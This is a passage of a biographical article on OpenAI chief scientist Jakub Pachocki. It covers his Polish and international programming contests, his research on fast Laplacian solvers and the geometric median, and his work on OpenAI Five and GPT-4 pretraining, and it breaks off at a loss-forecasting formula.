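# Jakub Pachocki: from Polish programming contests to chief scientist of OpenAI

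## Programming contests and study in Warsaw, to 2013

Jakub Pachocki, a computer scientist born in Poland in 1991, has been chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, since May 2024. The job is mainly to set the company's research road map, as Pachocki explained in *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), an episode of OpenAI's podcast. Pachocki first became known for competitive programming, as a school pupil in Gdynia and then as a student in Warsaw.

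### How a programming contest works

In competitive programming, entrants write programs under time pressure to solve set problems correctly and within a limit on running time. Each problem in the Polish Olympiad in Informatics, the national contest for school pupils, is a short story with an algorithmic question hidden inside it, according to the olympiad's anniversary brochure, *30 lat Olimpiady Informatycznej* (2023). The organisers run each contestant's program on test inputs that the contestant has never seen, chosen to catch wrong answers and to separate fast methods from slow ones. They also limit how much memory a program can use. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, the yearly world contest for school pupils, a human evaluator sat at the competitor's computer and typed in the test data until automatic grading took over in 1994.

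A correct program can still fail in a contest if it is too slow. For example, a task might be to find the two closest numbers among 100,000, with a time limit of two seconds. The obvious program compares every pair, which takes 100,000 × 99,999 / 2, or about 5 billion, comparisons. A better program sorts the numbers first, which takes about 1.7 million comparisons. The closest two must then be neighbours, so it needs only 99,999 more comparisons to find them. On a machine that makes 100 million comparisons a second, the first program takes 50 seconds and fails, while the second takes about two hundredths of a second and passes.

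Computer scientists describe this difference with the notation O(·). If n is the size of the input, a program runs in time O(f(n)) when, for some constant c and all large enough n, it takes at most c·f(n) steps. Comparing all pairs takes n(n−1)/2 steps, which is O(n²) because c can include the factor of 1/2. A good sorting method takes O(n log n). The notation describes only how the work grows with n, and leaves out details such as the computer's speed. If the input doubles to 200,000 numbers, the first program has four times as much work to do and the second slightly more than twice as much. Problem setters normally state the largest input they will use, so an experienced contestant can rule out whole classes of methods as too slow before writing any code.

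In a Polish interview, *Wewnętrzny monolog naszych maszyn! Moja droga* (2025), Pachocki recalled being drawn to tasks with a clear input and output where it was not obvious at first how a computer could get from one to the other. He enjoyed working out how to do it and showing that the computer could do it very quickly.

### School in Gdynia

Pachocki went to the Third High School in Gdynia, a port next to Gdańsk, though biographers have mixed up the two cities. The best evidence is a notice from the 2009/10 school year by the Gdańsk University of Technology (Politechnika Gdańska), *High School Programming League minęła półmetek*. It names Pachocki as a pupil of the Gdynia school and the winner of the third round of an online league with some 2,000 participants, and Ryszard Szubartowski as the school's contest supervisor. Pachocki described the school in an episode of the podcast Before AGI,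 *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), but the automatic transcript has "Gdansk" and "Professor Chubovski", which look like transcription errors. Some biographies give Gdańsk as Pachocki's birthplace, which may still be right. Meuwissen (2024) wrongly places the later Google and Facebook contests in a period of study in Gdynia, when Pachocki was at university in Warsaw.

The school's pupils won or shared first place in six of the first twenty Polish Olympiads, according to Olimpiada Informatyczna's list of winners. Two of those wins went to Filip Wolski, who also later worked at OpenAI.

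Szymon Sidor, another future OpenAI researcher, was a schoolmate. Both had come to the school largely because of Szubartowski. Pachocki said in *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* that Szubartowski showed pupils something interesting and then gave them a lot of freedom to pursue it. Sidor recalled learning about graph theory and matrices, which were well beyond the normal curriculum. Much of the learning took place at computer science camps, where the two probably first met. Pachocki recalled four week-long camps and one month-long summer camp each year, about two months in all.

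The Polish Olympiad was the main competition. *W poszukiwaniu wyzwań* (Diks, Idziaszek and colleagues, 2018), a University of Warsaw book of contest problems to which Pachocki contributed, describes three stages. Around a thousand pupils work on about five problems at home, some 400 go on to supervised five-hour sessions, and about 80 reach the final. The best four finalists represent Poland at the International Olympiad. Biographies credit Pachocki with six finals. The final is held once a year and Polish high school then lasted three years, so he must have reached his first final in lower secondary school, which fits his own remark that he was already absorbed in contests before high school. He never won the Polish final. Tomasz Kociumaka, later a co-author, won it in 2009.

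Some accounts exaggerate Pachocki's six finals. The narrator of *Wewnętrzny monolog naszych maszyn! Moja droga* credits him with six wins or top places at international informatics olympiads, and some written biographies contain a similar mistake. Pachocki's *Curriculum Vitae*, from a later fellowship at Harvard, lists one International Olympiad in Informatics, in 2009, and two regional informatics olympiads that same year.

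Pachocki won a silver medal at the 2009 International Olympiad in Informatics, held in Plovdiv, Bulgaria, in August. The olympiad's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings held in Plovdiv, Bulgaria* (2009) record 305 contestants from 78 countries. Countries send teams of four, but each contestant competes individually. According to CSTA's *The 2009 International Olympiad in Informatics* (2009), the contest consisted of two five-hour sessions on separate days, each with four problems worth 100 points apiece.

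### The World Finals of 17 May 2012

Pachocki began a computer science degree at the University of Warsaw in 2010 and began competing in teams. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three. According to Diks and colleagues, each team has one computer and five hours to work on between eight and twelve problems. The judges check each program when it is submitted and reply with a short verdict, such as accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded or crashed. A program earns nothing unless it passes every test. Because the three members share a keyboard, they have to keep deciding whose idea is ready to type in.

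Teams rank by the number of problems they solve, and lower penalty time breaks ties. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted answer, plus 20 minutes for every rejected try before it. A team that fails at minutes 70 and 85 and succeeds at minute 100 adds 100 + 2 × 20 = 140 minutes. A team that kept testing and got the same problem right on its first try at minute 130 would add only 130, despite finishing half an hour later. Failed tries at a problem the team never solves add no penalty.

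Pachocki finished fourteenth at his first World Finals, in 2011. The University of Warsaw hosted the finals the next year, and Pachocki competed on its team with Wojciech Śmietanka and Tomasz Kulczyński, who had won the International Olympiad outright in 2007. According to Diks and colleagues, 112 teams reached the finals from regional rounds with more than 8,000 teams from 2,219 universities in 85 countries. Polish television covered the event and interviewed the home team.

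Two teams, Warsaw and the St Petersburg university of information technology, mechanics and optics (ITMO), solved nine of the twelve problems, and ITMO won on penalty time. The contest's executive director, Poucher (2012), wrote in *Giving Students the Competitive Edge* that the two were "neck-and-neck" with only seconds to go. They were level on problems solved, but ITMO finished 377 penalty minutes ahead. CLIST's *Standings ACM-ICPC 2012 World Finals* (2012) lists 1,170 minutes for ITMO and 1,547 for Warsaw, an average of 130 and 172 minutes per solved problem.

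The third-placed team, from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, had a smaller penalty than Warsaw or ITMO, 1,131 minutes, but had solved only eight problems. Solving a tenth problem would therefore have given Warsaw the title regardless of penalty time, unless ITMO had also solved a tenth. Warsaw still received a gold medal for second place, because the top four teams all receive gold, according to the contest's press release, *Students from St. Petersburg State University of Information Technology, Mechanics & Optics* (2012).

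### Individual contests

Large technology companies also ran contests for individuals, open to both students and professionals. Pachocki came third in Google Code Jam in 2011 and won it in New York at the end of July 2012, beating 24 other finalists for a prize of $10,000. Michal Forišek, who had chaired the International Olympiad's International Scientific Committee in 2009, came third. The number of entrants is unclear. The Polish news agency's report in Science in Poland, *Jakub Pachocki of UW triumphs in Google programming competition* (2012), gives 20,000, while Pachocki's CV gives more than 35,000, and neither explains the count.

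Pachocki told the agency that he had been sure of winning the 2011 final, but the judges rejected the solution to one task because of a simple mistake. In 2012 there was another small mistake near the end, but the score was high enough despite it. He said people say that errors "can not be eliminated, but you have to try", and that contests had taught him to control stress and concentrate. He described the work as closer to mathematics or logic puzzles than to building a website, and said the important thing was to write correct programs quickly.

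About two months later, Pachocki placed second out of more than 3,500 contestants in the Algorithm category of the TopCoder Open in Orlando, Florida, according to Science in Poland's *Polish vice champions of TopCoder Open* (2012). Only eight contestants reach that final, where they compete in front of a live audience. He also placed second in Facebook's Hacker Cup in 2013. He kept competing during his doctorate and reached the Hacker Cup final again in 2014 and 2015.

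The main results, as Pachocki lists them:

| Year | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | International Olympiad in Informatics | Silver medal |
| 2009 | Central European Olympiad in Informatics | Gold medal |
| 2009 | Baltic Olympiad in Informatics | 1st |
| 2009 | Middle European Mathematical Olympiad | Silver medal |
| 2010, 2011 | Polish Collegiate Programming Contest | 1st |
| 2010, 2011 | Central European Regional Contest (ICPC qualifier) | 1st |
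| 2011 | ICPC World Finals | 14th |
| 2011 | Google Code Jam | 3rd |
| 2011 | Facebook Hacker Cup | 4th |
| 2011, 2012 | Governor's Cup of the Republic of Karelia | 1st |
| 2012 | ICPC World Finals | 2nd, gold medal |
| 2012 | Google Code Jam | 1st |
| 2012 | TopCoder Open, Algorithm | 2nd |
| 2013 | Facebook Hacker Cup | 2nd |
| 2015 | Challenge24 | 1st |
| 2015 | eth1, a trading contest at Carnegie Mellon | 1st |

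### Company or university

Pachocki interned as a software engineer at Facebook from July to September in both 2011 and 2012. At the end of his second year of study, he had still not decided between working for a prestigious corporation, starting his own business and pursuing academic work, he told Science in Poland. He liked the university for its people, because they could talk and perhaps reach scientific results together.

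Pachocki's first papers, published in 2012 and 2013, were on algorithms for strings of symbols. One was about counting "squares" (blocks that repeat immediately, as in *abab*) when the symbols lie along the branches of a tree. The co-authors included several people from the contest world: Kociumaka, the 2009 Polish champion; Jakub Radoszewski, who led the Olympiad's jury; Tomasz Waleń, a former winner; and Wojciech Rytter, a member of its first committee. From 2011 to 2013 Pachocki was also vice-chair of the Polish junior olympiad, which had been Szubartowski's idea.

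It is harder to say how much contest skill has to do with research in general. The setter of a contest problem has already solved it, so contestants know that a solution exists, that it runs within the time limit, and that a few hours should be enough to find it. Researchers have no such guarantee. In 2025, Pachocki explained in *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* that OpenAI had tried its AI models on olympiad problems because they require little knowledge but test the ability to think hard "for an hour or two or three". He told the Polish interviewer that year that really difficult problems take many months, and that someone has to form new hypotheses and build up an understanding along the way. Contests leave out most of that, as well as the choice of which question to work on, which is a large part of a chief scientist's job.

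Diks and colleagues go further, claiming that good contests teach diligence, self-discipline and teamwork and lay foundations for later work in the field. The book's contributors have done well, with posts at universities, Google and SpaceX, but they were prominent in Polish contests to begin with, and the book doesn't compare them with equally gifted students who never competed. The contests probably both found talent and trained it, but the careers alone cannot show in what proportion.

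Maximum flow, the problem of sending as much as possible through a network whose links have limited capacity, carried over directly from contests to Pachocki's research. He had always found it one of the "most magical" contest algorithms, and it was close to the subject of his doctorate. He completed his bachelor's degree in 2013 and left for Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Sidor, who had studied at Cambridge, also moved to the United States, to attend the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At school the two had been "more like colleagues", in Sidor's words. Pachocki says their friendship really grew with this move, which felt like a leap of faith, as they reassured each other from different universities.

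## Fast algorithms at Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, 2013 to 2017

Pachocki did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon from 2013 to 2016 under Gary Miller, who had recently helped design the fastest known method for solving a family of equations about networks. Pachocki joined that work in his first year, with two preprints dated January and February 2014. His thesis, *Graphs and Beyond: Faster Algorithms for High Dimensional Convex Optimization*, followed in 2016.

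Convex optimisation is the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, which has no other low points where the search could get stuck. "High dimensional" means the function depends on many numbers, such as one voltage for every point of a large electrical network. Two results from these years match the two parts of the title, graphs and beyond. Pachocki and six co-authors found a faster way to solve network equations, and he and four co-authors found a fast way to compute the geometric median, a kind of average that outliers affect less.

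Pachocki did all of this work with co-authors. His CV lists each paper's authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who did what.

### Equations on a network

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links between them, called edges. Each edge has a weight, which is larger for a stronger connection. The graph Laplacian is a matrix that encodes all this. Each vertex's total connection weight goes on the diagonal, and minus the weight of each connection goes elsewhere, with zeros where there is no edge. For a triangle with vertices A, B and C and three edges of weight 1, the Laplacian is:

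| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **C** | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Solving a Laplacian system means finding a list of numbers x such that Lx = b, where L is the Laplacian and b is a known list. If each edge of the triangle is a one-ohm resistor, b gives the current entering at each vertex and x gives the voltages. Suppose one amp enters at A and leaves at B. The equations are then:

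- 2x_A − x_B − x_C = 1
- −x_A + 2x_B − x_C = −1
- −x_A − x_B + 2x_C = 0

One solution is x_A = 1/3, x_B = −1/3 and x_C = 0, and adding the same constant to all three voltages gives another. Two thirds of an amp flows straight from A to B, and one third goes through C. This split wastes the least energy. The problem counts as convex optimisation because the solutions of Lx = b are exactly the lowest points of the bowl-shaped function ½xᵀLx − bᵀx.

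Algorithm designers care about these systems because a program can solve other network problems by solving a series of electrical ones. One example is maximum flow, the contest problem that Pachocki had found magical. In *A fast solver for a class of linear systems*, Koutis, Miller and Peng also cite many applications in engineering and science.

Schoolbook elimination takes on the order of n³ steps for n vertices, or 10¹⁸ for a million vertices. In 2004 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng gave the first solver that runs in nearly linear time, meaning time proportional to m, the number of edges, up to powers of log n. By 2011 Ioannis Koutis, Miller and Richard Peng had reduced this to about m·log n.

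### From a tree to a solver

These solvers never attack the full graph directly. They solve the same problem on a simpler graph, use the answer to correct a guess about the full graph, and repeat. Cohen, Kyng and colleagues (2014), in *Preconditioning in Expectation*, start from the simplest version of this loop, called Richardson iteration:

x′ = x − αZ⁻¹(Lx − b)

The term Lx − b measures how far the current guess x is from satisfying the equations, and α sets the step size. Applying Z⁻¹ means solving a system on the simpler graph, whose Laplacian is Z. Computer scientists call Z a preconditioner. If Z equaled L, one step with α = 1 would give the exact answer, but computing that step would be as hard as solving the original problem.

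The easiest connected graph to solve is a tree, which has no cycles. A vertex at the tip of a tree has only one neighbour, so its equation gives its voltage in terms of the neighbour's. The solver can remove that vertex and repeat the step, working inwards. A spanning tree is a tree made of edges from the original graph that reaches every vertex.

In the triangle from before, dropping the edge between A and B leaves the tree A–C–B. All the current on the tree has to go through C, so the tree's solution puts A at 1 volt, three times the true value of 1/3. Starting from a guess of zero everywhere, with α = 1/2, the first step goes halfway to the tree's solution and puts A at 1/2. The following steps give 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, and the error halves each time.

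The loop can be much slower on larger graphs, and stretch measures how much slower. Each edge has a length equal to one divided by its weight. The stretch of an edge is the length of the path through the tree between its two ends, divided by the length of the edge itself. In a cycle of n edges of length 1, any spanning tree leaves out one edge. The path between that edge's ends goes through all the others, so the edge's stretch is n − 1. This is 2 in the triangle and 999 in a cycle of 1,000 edges, where the loop may remove only about 0.2% of the error per step even with the best fixed step size.

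The solver compensates by putting some of the missing edges back. It samples edges at random, with probability proportional to their stretch, because the tree represents highly stretched edges worst. It gives each sampled edge a weight that offsets its chance of selection, so that the sample matches the original graph on average.

The number of samples needed grows with the total stretch of all the edges. Every edge in the tree has a stretch of 1, and in most graphs the rest have more, so the sample could easily be larger than the graph it is meant to simplify. The solver therefore first multiplies the weights of the tree by a factor κ, which divides every stretch by κ and reduces the number of samples accordingly. The resulting graph approximates the original less closely, and correcting for this takes about √κ iterations even with an accelerated version of the loop.

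The result is a tree with relatively few extra edges. Elimination removes the vertices with only one or two neighbours, which leaves a much smaller graph. The solver then repeats the process on that graph, producing a chain of ever smaller graphs.

### The solver of 2014

This recipe did not run in less than m·log n time because finding a good tree already took longer than that, and the sampling step used more edges than seemed necessary.

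In *Stretching Stretch*, Miller, Pachocki and colleagues (2014) removed the first obstacle. Their method builds a tree with low stretch in O(m log log n) time, while the fastest earlier method took O(m log n log log n). They allowed the tree to contain vertices that are not in the original graph, which made it simpler to build. They also gave high stretches less weight by raising each stretch to a power p between 0 and 1. With p = 1/2, an edge with a stretch of one million counts as only 1,000. This suits solvers because they can keep an extremely stretched edge in the simpler graph, where it adds only one edge however large its stretch.

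The discount also makes the mathematics easier. One standard way to build such a tree is to cut the graph into pieces, cut those into smaller pieces, and so on. If a cut separates the two ends of an edge while the pieces are still large, the edge gets a high stretch, but this is unlikely. Without the discount, the low probability and the high stretch cancel out, so each of roughly log n levels of cutting adds about log n to the expected stretch, for a total of about log² n. With the discount, the contributions shrink geometrically as the pieces get larger, and the total is on the order of logᵖ n for a fixed p. To make the algorithm fast, Miller and colleagues combined this top-down cutting with an older bottom-up method that merges nearby vertices into clusters. Their guarantee is weaker than one on ordinary stretch, and they left open whether anyone could build even better trees in O(m)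 time.

*Preconditioning in Expectation* dealt with the sampling step. Earlier solvers needed a random graph that, with high probability, approximated the original well in every direction at once. The standard way to guarantee this multiplies the number of samples by about log n. Researchers knew that much sparser graphs of the same quality existed, but the fastest known way to construct them took cubic time, which was too slow for a fast solver.

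Cohen and colleagues sampled without the extra factor of log n, drew a new random graph for each step, and proved that the error still shrinks on average. Some of the graphs may be poor approximations, but the next step uses a different one. With α = 1/10, the expected squared error falls by at least one part in 40 at every step, so it halves within 28 steps, whatever the size of the network.

A rough count shows how this saves a factor of √log n. With a good tree, the total stretch is about m·log n, or m·log n/κ after the solver makes the tree heavier. The older sampling needs log n times that many edges, m·log² n/κ, so κ has to be about log² n to bring the sample down to about m. The loop then takes about √κ = log n iterations of about m steps each. Without the extra factor of log n, κ only has to be about log n, so the loop takes about √log n iterations. For a million vertices, log₂ n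 is about 20, so the loop takes between four and five iterations instead of about 20.

The exact bound is an expected time of O(m log^(1/2) n · (log log n)^(3+δ) · log(1/ε)), where ε is the permitted error and δ is any positive constant. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. In 2014, Pachocki and the six others presented the result at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, as *Solving SDD Systems in Nearly O(m√log n) Time*. SDD stands for "symmetric diagonally dominant", a slightly wider class of matrices that includes Laplacians. The paper's seven authors are those of the two preprints combined.

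This was a theoretical advance, and the formula does not imply that the algorithm is fast in practice. If every hidden constant were 1, the (log log n)³ factor would outweigh the saving until n had more than 100 million digits. Cohen and colleagues had aimed for a simple presentation and believed that a finer analysis could reduce or remove that factor.

The bound remained the best known until 2021, when Arun Jambulapati and Aaron Sidford removed the √log n factor in *Ultrasparse Ultrasparsifiers and Faster Laplacian System Solvers*, making the running time linear up to powers of log log n. The solver in the Stanford thesis *New primitives for convex optimization and graph algorithms* still uses the same general approach, combining classical iterative methods with preconditioners and graph-based data structures.

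### The geometric median

Sidford had also been one of Pachocki's co-authors on the geometric median, along with Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Miller. Given n points a₁, …, aₙ in d dimensions, the geometric median is the point x that minimises the sum of the straight-line distances to them:

f(x) = ‖x − a₁‖ + ‖x − a₂‖ + … + ‖x − aₙ‖

The ordinary mean minimises the sum of the squared distances instead, which gives faraway points much more influence. The four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have both their mean and their geometric median at (0, 0). If someone mistypes the last point as (0, −1000), the mean moves to (0, −249.75), but the geometric median stays at (0, 0). The geometric median of the four corners of a convex quadrilateral is the point where the diagonals cross, and the mistake only makes one diagonal longer.

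The geometric median remains a good estimate even if almost half of the data is arbitrarily wrong, which makes it useful in statistics. It also helps cluster data and decide where to put a facility that serves many places. Pierre de Fermat posed the problem for three points in the early 1600s, and Evangelista Torricelli solved it with ruler and compass in the same century. For five points, no formula using only arithmetic and roots works in general, so algorithms look for an approximate answer, a point x with f(x) at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The most popular method, which Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937, does not always converge.

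*Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2016) compares two new algorithms with earlier ones. In the table, Õ means the bound leaves out logarithmic factors, and "poly" stands for some polynomial.

| Year | Method | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Interior point method with a standard analysis | Õ((d³ + d²n)·√n·log(1/ε)) |
| 2002 | Sampling | Õ(d·exp(O(ε⁻⁴))) |
| 2011 | Coreset, a small summary of the points | Õ(nd + poly(d, 1/ε)) |
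| 2013 | Multiplicative weights | Õ(d·n^(4/3)·ε^(−8/3)) |
| 2016 | Interior point method with a custom analysis | O(nd·log³(n/ε)) |
| 2016 | Stochastic gradient descent | O(d·ε⁻²) |

The input consists of nd numbers, so just reading it takes time proportional to nd. The running time of earlier methods either grew faster than that as points were added or became very long when the user wanted high accuracy. The new interior point method avoids both problems. The other new algorithm finds a rough answer using only a random sample of the points, so its running time does not depend on n.

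Using the faster of the two algorithms gives the paper's main bound of O(nd·log³(1/ε)), which has no n inside the logarithm. If ε is at least 1/√n, then ε⁻² is at most n, and the sampling algorithm takes O(nd) time. If ε is smaller, then n is less than 1/ε², so log(n/ε) is less than 3·log(1/ε), and the interior point method also runs within the bound.

Interior point methods are a standard tool of convex optimisation. They replace hard constraints with a barrier, a penalty that rises to infinity at the edge of the permitted region. A parameter t sets how much weight the original goal has relative to the barrier. When t is small, the problem is smooth and easy. As t grows, the best point moves along a curve called the central path towards the true answer, and the algorithm follows this curve in steps.

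According to the standard theory, t can grow only a little at each step, or the algorithm may lose the path. The geometric median would then take on the order of √n steps, or about 1,000 for a million points, before counting the extra steps for accuracy. Cohen and colleagues multiplied t by a constant factor each time and needed only O(log(n/ε)) increases.

They could do this because, when t grows by a small constant factor, the best point may move far along one line, which they called the "bad direction", but moves only a little at right angles to it. The algorithm finds the bad direction, searches along it for a place near the next point on the curve, and then uses an ordinary descent method to cover the remaining distance.

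The lowest value exactly on the line may not be close to the curve, so the algorithm searches a small ball around each position for the lowest value. It makes O(log(n/ε)) such checks for each increase of t, and each check takes O(nd·log(n/ε)) time. Multiplying these by the number of increases gives a total running time of O(nd·log³(n/ε)).

Cohen and colleagues knew of very few cases in which anyone had improved on the standard interior point theory, and of no other in which such a method had solved a classic optimisation problem in nearly linear time. But the argument depends on the particular geometry of this problem and does not give a general way to speed up interior point methods.

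### Other work, and Harvard

With Marek Cygan and others, Pachocki also studied the hardness of finding one graph inside another, where the aim is to show that no fast algorithm is possible. Other papers dealt with routing flow through directed networks and using sampling to find unusually dense groups in very large networks. From 2015 he sat on the scientific advisory board of deepsense, a Polish machine-learning company, which is the earliest link to AI on his CV.

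Pachocki was a visiting researcher at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley from August to December 2014, during his doctorate. Some biographies place this visit after the doctorate, even as late as 2019. The 2014 dates come from his CV, which is the better evidence. It was written during the Harvard fellowship that began in 2016, so it cannot describe a visit in 2019.

The fellowship was a postdoctoral post at Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences. According to Do IT in Poland's *Jakub Pachocki Appointed Chief Scientist at OpenAI* (2024), he worked in Jelani Nelson's group on designing efficient algorithms, particularly for machine learning. Both that article and Science in Poland describe the post as current in 2024, probably because they reused an old biography. Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017, so his stay at Harvard was short.

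*Optimal Lower Bounds for Universal Relation, and for Samplers and Finding Duplicates in Streams* (2017), which Pachocki wrote with Nelson and others, is about a communication problem called universal relation. Alice and Bob hold different strings of n bits. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must name a position where the strings differ. Alice could send her whole string, but if the two share random choices and accept a small, fixed chance of failure, a message on the order of log² n bits is enough. The paper proves that a message of smaller order is not.

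The result also limits programs that read a stream of data too long to store. Suppose one could find a repeated item using very little memory. Alice could run it on her data and send Bob the contents of its memory, and Bob could continue from there with his own data. That message would be shorter than the proven minimum, so no program can find a repeated item with so little memory.

Pachocki's theoretical papers kept appearing after he left for OpenAI. His page in the csauthors database of computer science publications lists one from 2018 on quickly estimating the length of the shortest cycle in a directed graph.

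## Research lead and director of research at OpenAI, 2017 to May 2024

Pachocki turned from theory to AI because of AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Until then he had expected true machine reasoning to take a long time and to need much larger computers and firmer mathematics, he explained in *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor*. Chess programs had not changed his mind, because he could see that they worked by searching through huge numbers of moves and judging positions by rules of thumb. Go has far too many possible moves for that. AlphaGo guided its search with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Others used the same kind of network to recognise images. Pachocki began to wonder how much theory AI needed, and whether researchers should study neural networks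 as a physical phenomenon instead.

He chose OpenAI largely for its people. Wojciech Zaremba, a Polish co-founder, had been trying to draw him into the field since before the company existed. Filip Wolski, the former olympiad winner, already worked there. Pachocki also enjoyed his interview with Alec Radford, a researcher, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist.

When Pachocki joined OpenAI in early 2017, it was a non-profit laboratory little more than a year old. He recalled in a 2026 interview, which The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, that it felt like "a very academic lab" that pursued many ideas without much focus on practical scaling. Scaling means improving AI systems mainly by using more computing power, with matching increases in data and model size.

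### OpenAI Five

On Pachocki's first day, Sutskever asked if he wanted to work on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's bases. The project used reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. Much of OpenAI's RL research at the time went into inventing new algorithms, but Pachocki and Sidor built the infrastructure to run an existing one on far more computers. They expected this to fail and wanted to learn from the failure, but it kept working, and they spent two years removing one bottleneck after another.

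*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes the resulting system, OpenAI Five. A typical game lasts 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. At each decision, the system receives about 16,000 numbers describing what its team can see and chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. Five copies of one network, which has about 159 million parameters, control the team's five characters, known as heroes.

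The network learned by playing against itself:

1. Thousands of games ran in parallel. In 80% of them the latest version of the network played itself, and in the rest it played an older version.
2. The system scored what happened. Winning alone would have been too rare a signal, so it also gave rewards for events such as collecting resources. It subtracted the other team's rewards, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss.
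3. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization adjusted the parameters to make actions that had turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how much the network changed at once.
4. The game machines fetched the new parameters about once a minute and carried on playing.

A simple method could be expected to fail in long games, because a good decision may not bring a reward until many minutes later. RL systems usually discount later rewards, so a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is slightly less than 1. Berner and colleagues measured how far ahead the system looked with the horizon H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. When they continued training a skilled version with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, it won more often.

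In early training, using more computers to process eight times as much data per update made learning only about 2.5 times as fast. Learning also slowed significantly when the data was just eight versions out of date, a delay of a few minutes in a project of many months.

The main run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, with about 180 days of actual training. It used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, give or take 50. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the total was about 7 × 10²² operations. The game and the code kept changing during the run. More than twenty times, the team transferred what the network had learned into a modified network instead of starting again, a procedure it called surgery. A fresh run on the final version of the code later needed only 150 petaflop/s-days and beat the original system in over 98% of games.

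On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Later that month, it played members of the public over four days and won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. The system won about 99% of the rest.

However, the system did not play the full game. It could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the matches left out a few items. It followed hand-written rules for what to buy, and it read the state of the game as data instead of from a screen. The result showed that a known method, given enough computation, could reach champion level in a very complicated game, at least in this restricted form.

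The paper lists its authors alphabetically, but its note on contributions credits Pachocki and Sidor with setting the research direction throughout. They also developed the first version of Rapid, the system that spread the training over many machines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives the same account of the project's origins in an undated blog post, *Jakub and Szymon*. He adds that the conventional wisdom then was that RL did not scale.

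### The turn to scale

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) says that OpenAI "deeply internalized" the importance of computing power around 2017, after several projects had kept improving as they grew. OpenAI then sought far more computing power than it had planned and concentrated on a few directions that could use it. Pachocki names self-play, robotics and language as the projects that mattered. The self-play evidence must have come from early Dota work, probably the one-on-one player that OpenAI demonstrated in 2017, because the main OpenAI Five run had not yet begun.

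The language project mattered most. Radford, Sutskever and a colleague trained a network to predict the text of product reviews, and it learned to tell whether each was positive or negative without anyone labelling them. In *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor*, Pachocki calls this the big jump, because it suggested that a model could pick up meaning just by predicting text. This is the idea behind pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI's GPT models followed from this idea.

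### Posts before chief scientist

The fullest list of Pachocki's posts is an unofficial profile, *Jakub Pachocki*, on the organisation-chart website The Org. It gives everything in this table up to November 2021:

| From | Post |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Research lead, Dota team |
| 2019 | Research lead, reasoning team |
| 2021 | Research lead, science of deep learning |
| November 2021 | Principal of research |
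| Autumn 2023 | Director of research |
| May 2024 | Chief scientist |

OpenAI Five finished training in April 2019, so Pachocki could not have led it in 2021 or later. Yet he is commonly said to have become director of research in 2021 and then led both OpenAI Five and GPT-4. The confusion may come from the announcement of the new chief scientist (2024), in which OpenAI credits him with both projects in the same sentence as the directorship and gives no dates. Biographers may also have mistaken the 2021 post of principal for that of director.

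The best evidence for when Pachocki became director is an article in The New York Times on 18 November 2023, *The Fear and Tension That Led to Sam Altman's Ouster at OpenAI*, in which Cade Metz reported that the promotion had happened in recent weeks. This fits with Kahn's report for Fortune on the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, in which Kahn called Pachocki "a member of OpenAI's technical staff", although companies often use that phrase loosely. Pachocki therefore led the pretraining of GPT-4 before he became director.

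"Science of deep learning" meant finding out why training runs behave as they do. Mistakes are hard to notice because a network usually learns something even when part of the setup is wrong. In one case, Pachocki and Sidor found that the pieces of text in each training batch were not independent, although the mathematics of training assumes they are. They spent several days redesigning how the system handled its data, and the models improved modestly.

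Another problem was how to choose settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters, for a model too expensive to train twice. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which Pachocki and Sidor co-authored, offered a solution. It showed how to set up networks so that the best settings stay roughly the same as the network grows, which lets researchers find them on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

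### GPT-4 and the predicted loss

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The way its builders forecast its performance is a clear example of what Pachocki's group was trying to do.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) lists Pachocki as "Overall lead, optimization lead" for pretraining, with Sidor as vice lead for optimisation. Other people led the work on images, long documents, and reinforcement learning and alignment (getting an AI system to act as people intend and by human standards), so Pachocki is more accurately described as the leader of GPT-4's pretraining than of GPT-4 as a whole. According to Analytics India Magazine, Altman called the model a team effort but singled out Pachocki's leadership and technical vision in pretraining. Pachocki compared the work to building a spaceship, where every component has to be right and nothing can break.

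A run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the team wanted to know in advance how well it would go. Their main measure was loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. They fitted this formula to the results of smaller runs:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

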